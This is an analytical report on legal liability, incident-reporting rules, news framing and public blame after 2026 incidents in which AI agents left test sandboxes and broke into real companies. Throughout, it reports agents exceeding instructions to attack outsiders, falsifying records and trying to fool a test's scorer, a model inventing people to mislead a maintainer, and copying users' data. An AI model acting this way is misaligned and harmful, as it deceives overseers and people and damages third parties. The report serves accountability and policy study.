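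The table shows whom each explanation tends to help or hurt. A developer that ran its own model counts as both developer and operator.

| Type of claim | Operator explanation | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US, England) | Helps the victim against the operator. Helps a developer that was not running the AI. | Helps the operator only if the behaviour was hard to foresee. Hurts a developer that trained or tested the model carelessly. |
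| Civil claims covered by AB 316 (California) | Helps the victim. Lets a defendant shift part of the fault to another company. | Helps no defendant as a plea that the AI acted alone. May still support a defence that the harm was unforeseeable. |
| Misleading the public (California, US federal) | Hurts a company that promised secure testing. | Gives that company little help. Hurts a developer that promised a well-behaved model. |
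| Product liability (US) | Helps the developer if a customer misused the product or altered it. | Helps the injured person and hurts the developer. |
| Product liability (EU, new directive) | Gives the developer little help against an injured bystander. Helps it more if the injured person was the careless customer. | Helps the injured person and hurts the developer. |
| Computer crime (US, UK) | Helps the company and its staff if they were merely careless. Hurts them if they knew of the intrusion and let it continue. | Helps the company and its staff, because no person intended the access. Hurts a victim whose civil claim depends on the same offence. |
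| Contract between the companies | Usually hurts the party that promised to isolate or supervise the AI. | Hurts the developer if it made promises about the model. Otherwise hurts the customer, who bears any loss above the cap. |

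## How do reporting rules and incident databases record the cause?

A company's explanation of an AI incident can determine whether it has to report the incident to a regulator. Under California's law, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer. Blaming a misconfigured sandbox therefore tends to exempt the event from reporting. The company's explanation also affects how public databases label and count the event.

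### California's four triggers

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

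1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

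A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also be doing one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face fits both descriptions but falls far below the casualty and damage thresholds.

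Loss of control that causes no injury is not reportable. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some of the categories to events that result in harm. Deception is the only remaining trigger that requires no harm, and the only one that depends on how the model behaved towards its developer.

### Did the 2026 incidents qualify?

Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The site also reported that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

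Snow's conclusion is defensible but not obvious. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the deception trigger in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each part uncertain. They could not tell from the public record whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Outside investigators later found that agents had falsified some records and aimed to fool the test's scorer, which strengthens the case for deception.

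The evaluation exception probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exception covers only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

The hardest condition to meet is increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries meets it. But hundreds of agents breaking into a company without supervision is some evidence that they could do something worse.

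Anthropic's incidents are further from the reporting threshold. In July, Anthropic said the models believed they were in a simulation, which would mean they deceived nobody. In September, it blamed biased reasoning, which is closer to self-deception than to deceiving Anthropic. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 invented people to mislead a software maintainer. But the law covers only deception of the developer, so a model can lie extensively to others without triggering a report.

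Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law makes a developer decide whether its model deceived it before requiring a report, even though often only an investigation can establish this. A company that sincerely believes the operator was at fault has no reason to file, so the state may never receive the evidence that would challenge that explanation.

A developer's report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but it need not state a cause. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The law also bars developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer should not be penalised for an honest first explanation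 that later proves wrong.

### New York and the pressure for change

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four triggers, but the New York State Senate says it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also adopted the definition, according to Arnold and Llerena.

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The explanation of an event can therefore affect when the developer must report it, as well as whether it must. If a revision like Anthropic's made a non-reportable event reportable, the company could argue that the 72 hours began only with the new evidence.

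The RAISE Act also does not stop a large developer from asserting that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. "Factor" is broad enough to include a model's own behaviour, though the clause does not make that a valid defence in court.

California may tighten its rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the intrusion, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. On 18 November, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory standards.

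### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by its consequences. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

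This wording covers both misconfigurations and misbehaving models if the harm is serious enough. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the wording leaves out near misses.

The definition applies to two sets of duties. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, must report incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure. The Act set this duty to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements to December 2027 or later. The date makes little difference to the incidents of 2026, because a hacking test is not a high-risk use.

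In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It also asks for a root-cause analysis that covers both the model's outputs and any failed safeguards, which is far more than California requires.

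Even so, the Act may not have covered most of the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents involved ran an unreleased prototype, and the Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The argument for reporting is stronger for the other agents, which ran a model that OpenAI sells. The most plausible ground for requiring Anthropic to report is fundamental rights, since Opus 4.7 downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories. Whether that ground applies would depend on whose data it was and how serious the breach of data protection law was.

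| Event | California, and New York from 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A misconfigured sandbox lets a model onto the internet, but it harms nobody | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A model breaks in and copies data, but injures nobody | Only if damage exceeds $1 billion or the deception trigger applies | Possibly, if it seriously harms property or breaches fundamental-rights law |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but does no harm | Reportable if it meets the other conditions of the deception trigger | Not reportable |
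| A model deceives a stranger, who stops it in time | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model and somebody is seriously hurt | Reportable | Reportable |

### What the databases record

Public databases include many events that the laws leave out. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated", a term that does not specify the cause. It offers several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that none has been applied to the whole collection. One scheme, from MIT, records whether the event was intentional, when it happened, and which "entity" caused it, so an editor has to choose between a human and an AI even when the cause is disputed.

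The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI incidents and uses AI to label them. It defines an incident as harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so an event can qualify whether it is blamed on the operator or on the AI. By 2 September 2026, the monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* attributed the harm to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". This wording confuses the two explanations, because a model that attacks the wrong company after someone leaves a connection open may not have malfunctioned.

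The label was also incomplete when the monitor produced it. The entry apparently drew on coverage of Anthropic's 31 August announcement, since it mentions a halt in training and organisational changes. Anthropic had already named two alignment issues alongside the security failure in that announcement, but the entry mentions neither. The entry also lists the AI's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were trying to break into systems. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view. A researcher who counted causes from the entry as it then stood would still have filed all of Anthropic's incidents under misconfiguration and missed the fuller assessment Anthropic published a week later.

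*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) offers a more careful scheme. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents and then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but in an unsuitable setting.

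Hoffmann accepts that several mechanisms can operate at once, which suits the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's intrusion, for example, involved both an AI failure and an oversight failure. An open sandbox is harder to classify, because the mistake comes before any supervision and the setting is unsuitable only by accident. The scheme also leaves out negligence. Hoffmann notes that many incidents lie between accident and intention, including cases of reckless disregard for foreseeable harm. Unclear cases are still classed as unintentional, because outsiders rarely see how companies made their decisions. This rule is reasonable for sorting news reports, but readers could easily take "unintentional" to mean that nobody was at fault.

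Companies' responses to incidents are another source of data. In *When AI Fails, What's Next*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three databases, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to extract what organisations and others reportedly did in response. They could classify 6,893 of the entries. They added four categories, including "Avoidance & Denial", to an existing list of safety measures, and found at least one of the new categories in 77 to 81 per cent of the classified entries. The new categories also include lawsuits, restrictions and financial measures, so this does not mean that most companies deny responsibility.

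Popchanovska and colleagues draw on a theory of crisis communication that groups scapegoating with denial, and argue that denial can prolong harm by withholding information that regulators and courts need. An explanation that blames the operator could therefore be an admission or an evasion. When OpenAI lists its own missed warnings, it accepts responsibility, but a company that blames a contractor for the same kind of fault may be avoiding it. Because the study uses only one article per entry, it also cannot show whether a company later changed its account.

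### What a single cause field loses

Suppose a database holds 100 incidents. In 60 of them, both a faulty set-up and the model's disposition were necessary for the harm. A faulty set-up alone explains 25, and the model alone explains 15. (The numbers are invented.)

| How editors record the cause | Set-up | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One cause, choosing the set-up when both apply | 85 | 15 |
| One cause, choosing the model when both apply | 25 | 75 |
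| Every cause that applies | 85 | 75 |

The first two rows would support opposite policies, even though the incidents are the same. Only the third row shows that better setups and better models would each have prevented most of the harm.

The choice of cause can change how many incidents are counted. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. The break-ins by four developers' models could count as one incident if the cause was Irregular's faulty test environments. If the cause was the models' behaviour, there were at least seven incidents, including Anthropic's four and one for each of the three companies that Google's Gemini entered.

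Sidhu and colleagues reviewed how regulators and independent projects define, classify, monitor, report and analyse incidents. They concluded that the lack of standard monitoring and reporting was a significant gap. They consider the variety of classification schemes less of a problem, since people use different schemes to answer different questions.

On one proposed report form, reporters first describe what the system observably did and are told to avoid causal explanations. In a later part, they can tick several suspected factors, including the model, the deployment and the organisation. They mark some facts, such as dates, as known, estimated or unknown, and can file follow-up reports as they learn more.

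A form for agent incidents could go further by giving the model, the set-up, the supervision and the evidence a section each. Arnold and Llerena's list of unanswered questions about the OpenAI intrusion would supply many of the fields. Completed for that incident, it might look like this:

| Section | What it asks | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which models acted, what did they do, and what limits had they been given? | About 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company, despite instructions to use only one specified flaw |
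| Set-up | What could the models reach, which safeguards were off, and was the task possible? | A shared package store offered a route to the internet; the usual filters were off; some tasks were impossible |
| Supervision | Who was watching, what warnings came, and what did people do? | Staff traced an alert on 27 June but let the test continue; OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July |
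| Evidence | How does the reporter know each of these things, and who has checked? | Logs and outside investigators support the account of the agents' actions; motives rest on written reasoning; the account of staff decisions is mostly OpenAI's own |

The evidence section matters most when a company revises its account. Anthropic could have left its description of the models' actions largely unchanged in September while lowering its confidence in their stated beliefs. The form would take longer to fill in, and a company might leave the supervision section vague for fear of being sued.

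### Can AI borrow aviation's blameless investigations?

Aviation deals with that fear by separating safety investigations from blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. In the United States, NTSB reports cannot be used in damages suits, and pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

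The benefit is that an engineer at OpenAI who dismissed an alert, or one at Irregular who skipped a check, is more likely to explain why if doing so will not end their career.

The objection to blameless reporting is that it can shield companies. Much of the protection in aviation is for individuals with limited power over the system, and a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a weaker claim to it. A company could also put its most embarrassing facts into a protected report and then try to keep them out of court.

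Aviation limits this danger by protecting safety investigations while allowing other inquiries to proceed. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, safety investigators published their findings, and US prosecutors separately charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion. The separation is imperfect. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB's "probable cause" reached the public as a verdict on the driver.

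California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, but no independent body has a duty to investigate an incident and publish its findings, as the NTSB does after a major air accident.

A fairer version for AI would protect employees who report honest mistakes. It would also stop claimants from using a company's early guesses about cause as admissions, but courts could still use the underlying logs and messages. Neither protection would cover anyone who concealed an incident or knowingly ignored a serious danger. An independent investigator would have to publish the final account.

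## How do journalists describe AI incidents, and what do readers conclude?

Journalists often wrote headlines about the 2026 incidents with the AI as the actor, but most people in a British poll still blamed the company. Experiments so far suggest that describing an AI as if it were a person has little immediate effect on whom readers hold responsible, and that what the AI was free to choose matters much more.

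### The same events under different headlines

On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The next day, the Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026), a story from The New York Times, attributed the attack to the models, while TechCrunch's *How an OpenAI’s human mistake led to the AI-powered hack* (2026) attributed it to errors in setting up the test.

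Coverage of Anthropic's announcement on 30 July varied just as much. Fox Business stayed close to the company's wording in *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The Indian news agency IANS put the lapse first in *Anthropic discloses AI testing security lapse as Claude accessed real-world systems* (2026). Among trade publications, CRN called the event an "autonomous hack" in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), while SecurityInfoWatch called it a "testing mishap" in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026).

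The UK institute disclosed its own incident in August. Infosecurity Magazine covered it in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), and Civil Service World covered it in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026).

The table shows who or what acts in these eight headlines. The selection illustrates the range of wordings but does not show how common each one was.

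| Report | Date (2026) | Who or what acts in the headline | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Irish Times | 22 July | OpenAI "says"; its models "went rogue" | OpenAI |
| TechCrunch | 22 July | A "human mistake" leads to the hack | Security experts |
| Sinkewicz | 30 July | Anthropic "says"; AI models "accessed" systems | Anthropic |
| IANS | 31 July | Anthropic "discloses" a lapse; Claude "accessed" systems | Anthropic |
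| Alspach | 31 July | No verb for the event; the hack is "autonomous" | Anthropic |
| Simmons | 31 July | A "testing mishap" shows the need for controls | Security experts, Anthropic |
| Muncaster | 5 August | "Frontier models" misbehave | The UK institute |
| Dunton | 6 August | The institute "flags" an incident | The UK institute |

The two headlines whose subject was a human error or a "mishap" came from reports that drew on outside security experts. Eight hand-picked examples cannot establish a pattern, but a link between expert sources and such headlines would not be surprising.

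A larger count would have its own problem, because outlets copy one another. At least two newspapers ran the Associated Press's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), and NPR used almost the same headline. Counting these as separate judgements about the cause would exaggerate how many journalists reached that view independently.

A headline can also give a different impression from the text beneath it. Dunton's headline is neutral, but the line below it describes the models as going "rogue". Horne's (2026) Android Authority article is titled *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, but it opens by reminding readers that people have to seal the tests and that people make mistakes.

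Some differences in wording reflected disagreement about the facts. Alspach wrote that Anthropic's models "managed to escape" their isolated environments, while IANS wrote that they had not deliberately escaped. Both cited Anthropic's announcement, and IANS reported it accurately, since the models had no barrier to break. The word "escape" describes what OpenAI's agents did much better.

### Why early reports follow the company's account

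The day after OpenAI's admission, journalists had very few other sources. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) listed three relevant documents: a research paper from May about the test, Hugging Face's announcement of the intrusion, and OpenAI's post. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it wrote its announcement, so only OpenAI's post could explain what the agents had been doing.

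A week later, Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) still noted the gap between the two companies' disclosures in its title. OpenAI did not publish its technical report, which described the missed warnings of May and June, until five weeks after its first statement. Reporters in July could have doubted OpenAI's account but could not have described mistakes that OpenAI had not yet disclosed.

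Headlines also work best with an actor and a strong verb. "Models hacked a company" has both, whereas a shared package store with a route to the internet takes a paragraph to explain. A headline writer can make the company the actor instead. The Stack wrote "OpenAI: We (inadvertently) hacked Hugging Face (sorry)", though it noted that OpenAI had not apologised. The security expert Bruce Schneier titled his post *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI’s Cyberattack on Hugging Face*. Naming the company makes clear whose agents were involved, but without a word like "inadvertently" it could suggest that OpenAI meant to attack.

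The Engadget headline *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) uses "admits", which suggests wrongdoing by OpenAI, but also "on their own", which weakens that suggestion by implying that the models acted independently.

Reporters' choice of experts also affects how an incident is described. Security specialists tend to ask how someone could have stopped the attack. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, called the incident a major operational failure in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* and was impatient with people who saw it as the birth of "agent civilisations". The Next Web reported in *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* that security researchers considered the techniques old and ones any capable human team would use.

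AI policy researchers are more likely to ask how much the AI did without direction. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NPR that he had never seen a language model act with so much autonomy in a cyber operation. This is compatible with the security researchers' view, since an attack that uses old techniques can still be new if no person was directing it.

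### Did the corrected explanation reach the same readers?

Anthropic's incidents are a good test because the company changed its explanation within six weeks. Sinkewicz reported the first explanation on the evening Anthropic released it, and at least five other outlets had reported it by the end of the next day.

The first version included a claim about what the models believed. IANS repeated it as fact, writing that Claude had attacked the systems "[b]elieving the real-world systems it encountered were part of the simulation". Anthropic later said it was no longer confident in that claim.

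On 31 August, Anthropic added two alignment issues to its explanation. SecurityWeek covered the announcement two days later in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). The headline combines the company's response with a product launch and does not indicate that the explanation had changed. Someone who read the IANS story in July and only this headline in September would have had no reason to doubt that Claude was simply confused.

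Nobody appears to have counted the coverage of the two versions, so we don't know how many fewer people read the second. OpenAI's revision seems to have received more attention. On 27 August, Infosecurity Magazine reported that unauthorised message boards were central to the breach, under a headline quoting OpenAI calling the incident a "warning shot" to the world, and Axios led with the warnings the company had missed. OpenAI's report described new events, which are easier to turn into news than a new interpretation of old ones.

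In January 2026, an error about Grok spread through several major outlets before anyone corrected it. They reported that xAI was fixing lapses in its safeguards after the chatbot had generated sexualised images of children. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, explains that xAI had not said this. Reuters had asked the company for comment and received its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Its journalists then apparently mistook a post by Grok for a fuller answer. A user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology", and its reply included a promise that xAI was reviewing the problem.

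Newsweek, CNBC and The Guardian published adaptations of the original Reuters story before Reuters amended its article and headline. By then, xAI had received credit for remorse and repairs that it had not offered.

### Is it wrong to write that an AI "went rogue"?

The main objection to such language is that it distracts from the people responsible. In *'Going rogue'*, published in Fortune, Ahmed (2026) complained that models are now said to "escape" like prisoners and "hallucinate" when they malfunction. If the public believes that agents act autonomously, he argued, human responsibility for what companies are building "dissipates".

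Correcting language that describes AI as if it were a person can introduce new errors. Ahmed quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of Anthropic's incidents that the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". This is an overstatement, because Anthropic told its models to break into a practice target but did not tell Mythos 5 to publish malicious software in a public library. According to Dunton, the UK institute wrote that its agent "was never instructed to deceive".

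In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes an agent as a loop in which an ordinary program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. The model has learned to produce plausible text, and a plausible next step in a hacking exercise may be one that no decent person would take. Newport compares running such a system unattended to strapping a powered grass trimmer to a dog. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, people blame the owner for attaching something dangerous to an unpredictable animal, rather than saying that the dog went rogue.

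Comparing an AI to a dog that jumps the fence explains responsibility well but causes less well. In the UK institute's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders and Opus 5.5 never did. If unpredictable output in a loop were the whole explanation, models running in similar loops should misbehave at roughly similar rates. Some dogs, too, are far more likely than others to jump the fence, partly because of their training. An AI can also be dangerous without rebelling. One of Newport's readers added that the machine in the "paperclip maximiser", a well-known thought experiment about a dangerous AI, also does what its makers asked, while ignoring requirements they forgot to specify.

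Defenders of ordinary verbs can reply that they often give the shortest accurate description. "The agent copied the data" describes what happened and correctly implies that no person chose to copy it. "Decided" can also be accurate if readers take it to mean that the system selected one action from several. However, as Dubach notes, people chose the goal, the tools and the permissions, even though the models took many steps without a person approving each one.

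The strongest version of this reply justifies verbs of action better than it justifies claims about minds. Activity logs can show that an agent published a package, but not that it wanted to or was being devious. "Rogue" is worse still, because it suggests that an AI has turned against its makers, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to get a high score on OpenAI's test.

The Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, advises journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), written for lawmakers, recommends verbs such as "classify" and "rank" and reserves "decide" for people and institutions. That advice works when a bank uses a credit score to refuse a loan, because somebody at the bank chose to rely on the score. It is less useful when an AI agent attacks a stranger and no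 person or institution decided that it should.

The Brookings article's other recommendation, to name the developers and operators involved, would help journalists more. A headline such as "OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test OpenAI failed to contain" uses active verbs for both the AI and the company. It is longer than "AI went rogue" but still practical. "Testing mishap" avoids person-like language but doesn't identify who made a mistake.

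It is unclear how often journalists use humanising language about AI. In *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, Draisey (2026) reports that two researchers searched a large database of news writing for such language and found less than they had expected. Their study covered AI news in general, and stories about alarming incidents may contain more of this language.

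### Does the wording change whom readers blame?

Ahmed's worry is partly a testable prediction about readers, and an early experiment gave it some support. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein and colleagues described an image-making program to some people as a tool and to others as an agent, and the description changed how people divided credit among the humans involved.

The largest recent test of anthropomorphic language found that it had little effect on readers' views. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that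 nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible they were for various harms. They also answered questions about jobs, control and safety testing.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Across both technologies, twelve of the thirteen measures, including all three measures of responsibility, favoured no meaningful effect, and the thirteenth was inconclusive. A separate group of 97 people who read articles about catastrophic risks became much more negative about AI's effect on society, which shows that people could change their minds in one sitting. But even this group barely changed how much responsibility they gave to users and developers.

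This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect of person-like language, with two reservations. The results on user and AI responsibility were inconclusive for the language-model articles alone. The more important reservation is that participants read general explanations of AI and then judged unrelated short scenarios. Nobody read about the same incident described both as a model going rogue and as a company leaving a test open. Those descriptions also emphasise different facts, which may matter more than the choice of verb. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists distorted accountability among its main concerns but calls for more controlled and long-term research.

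### Autonomy moves blame from the user to the AI

Changing the facts has a much larger effect. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI that made money for a user by hacking bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions, then rated the user's and the AI's blame from 0 to 100.

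| What the AI chose | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The method: the user asked only for money | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

The gap in blame between user and AI was large in the first version (a standardised effect size of 0.96) and moderate in the others (0.48 and 0.44). Blame shifted when the AI chose the method, and letting it also choose the goal made almost no further difference. Readers may therefore judge an agent that chose its own method about as harshly as one that also chose its own goal.

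People still blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. In Carro and Lagnado's original story, a human asked for money and an AI chose to hack the banks, and the AI's average blame was 74. When they reversed the roles, the human's average blame was about 94.

Another group of 159 people, whose stories also included the AI's developer, gave the result most relevant to the incidents of 2026. They blamed the developer heavily, rating its blame at 78 out of 100 when it had ignored its own safety tests to get to market sooner. Including the developer in the stories lowered the user's blame but left the AI's largely unchanged. This counts against a simple version of Ahmed's worry, because participants blamed an autonomous AI without excusing the company that made it.

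Participants judged the developer about as harshly for never running safety tests as for ignoring the results. The law treats knowingly disregarding a danger as worse than carelessness, but participants apparently did not. The comparison is imperfect because the two stories also differed in how much the AI acted by its own choice.

Earlier studies of automated cars show that blame depends heavily on the situation. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed the automated system less when it shared the driving with a human and both made mistakes. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame. Franklin and colleagues later found something closer to the opposite, with more blame for automated drivers across the situations they tested. Neither study used the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face.

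*Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* analysed Twitter posts about AI incidents. Users often held the AI accountable for the bad outcome, but they judged humans by their intentions.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

A court cannot collect damages from an AI, so jurors who blame one have to assign that blame to another party. To study how they reassign it, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of which involved an AI that deleted a business's data. Jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again.

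Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the blame in at least one case. One juror who gave it 65 per cent of the blame in the data-loss case reasoned that it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first".

Three jurors who started from the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript show what can happen next:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
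|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who moved the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror who scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who moved blame towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the loss were $100,000 and the court reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would recover $90,000 under the first juror's finding and $75,000 under the last juror's.

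In 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its blame moved to the victim or the user when the AI was removed from consideration. Much of this happened because the remaining shares of blame were scaled up in proportion, as with the second juror. By a stricter measure that allows for scaling, the figure was 27 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". It gives critics of "the AI did it" a better argument than the one about language, because blame placed on the AI may end up on the person it harmed.

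The study had no control group that divided the blame twice with the AI as an option both times, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the case. The correlations were about 0.1, too weak to distinguish from zero. Like Hou and colleagues' results, this suggests that people can blame a machine without thinking of it as a person.

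### What polls show about public blame

In the 2026 poll that most closely matches the summer's incidents, YouGov asked Britons who is most to blame when AI goes rogue. Between 55 and 58 per cent in every age group chose the AI company. Overall, 8 per cent chose the government or regulators, 7 per cent chose the company whose systems the AI had breached, and 14 per cent did not know. Among over-65s, 21 per cent blamed individual researchers or engineers, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of younger people.

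These answers add up to roughly 100 per cent, so YouGov apparently did not offer the AI as an option. The poll therefore shows which humans people blame, but not whether they would rather have blamed the AI. Still, most respondents held a company responsible despite a story about "rogue" AI. About 64 per cent also wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes.

American polling is less direct. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for a campaign group, 59 per cent agreed that people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers or deployers liable, while only 20 per cent wanted Congress to protect the companies. But the question was loaded, because the option to protect companies used helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon as its example of unintended harm.

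Support for holding companies responsible also depends on what the company did. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (March 2026) reported that only 12 per cent of 1,000 American adults ranked the platform that hosted harmful AI-generated political content as the most responsible party. A platform that hosts someone else's content is further from the harm than a developer running its own agents, and none of these American survey questions covered that kind of developer.

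## Does either explanation let the company off too lightly?

Most Britons in YouGov's poll blamed the AI company, but they did not say what they blamed it for. In the summer and autumn of 2026, some commentators argued that talk of "rogue AI" hid ordinary carelessness, and others that talk of "misconfiguration" hid a dangerous model. Both complaints are justified, because blaming only the model leaves out the precautions the company's staff skipped, while blaming only the set-up leaves out how the company trained the model and why it kept using it.

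### "Rogue AI" as an excuse for carelessness

Miers (2026), a law professor and computer scientist, argued in September that most if not all of the break-ins happened because engineers moved too fast and misconfigured their own test environments. She compared the agents to a robot dog that nudges "an already open door".

Her argument also explains how competent companies could make such mistakes. Security teams never fix every flaw. They rank flaws by risk, based partly on what human hackers can do. AI now finds and combines flaws faster than any human, so a flaw that a team could once reasonably leave for later has become an easy target. Miers sees this as a reason to build research environments as if the software running in them were hostile.

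*The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post, reports that half a dozen security professionals made similar points to CSO Online in October. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said of the Hugging Face attack that "there literally was a hole". The professionals also thought that AI developers reject advice from people who have built sandboxes for decades, because the developers treat security as a branch of AI safety and consider themselves the experts on AI safety. If so, this would help explain why several companies made similar mistakes.

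Some of these critics have products to sell. The chief executive of Above Security called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), which also noted a growing market of start-ups that secure AI sandboxes. He may be right, but his company benefits if customers agree with him.

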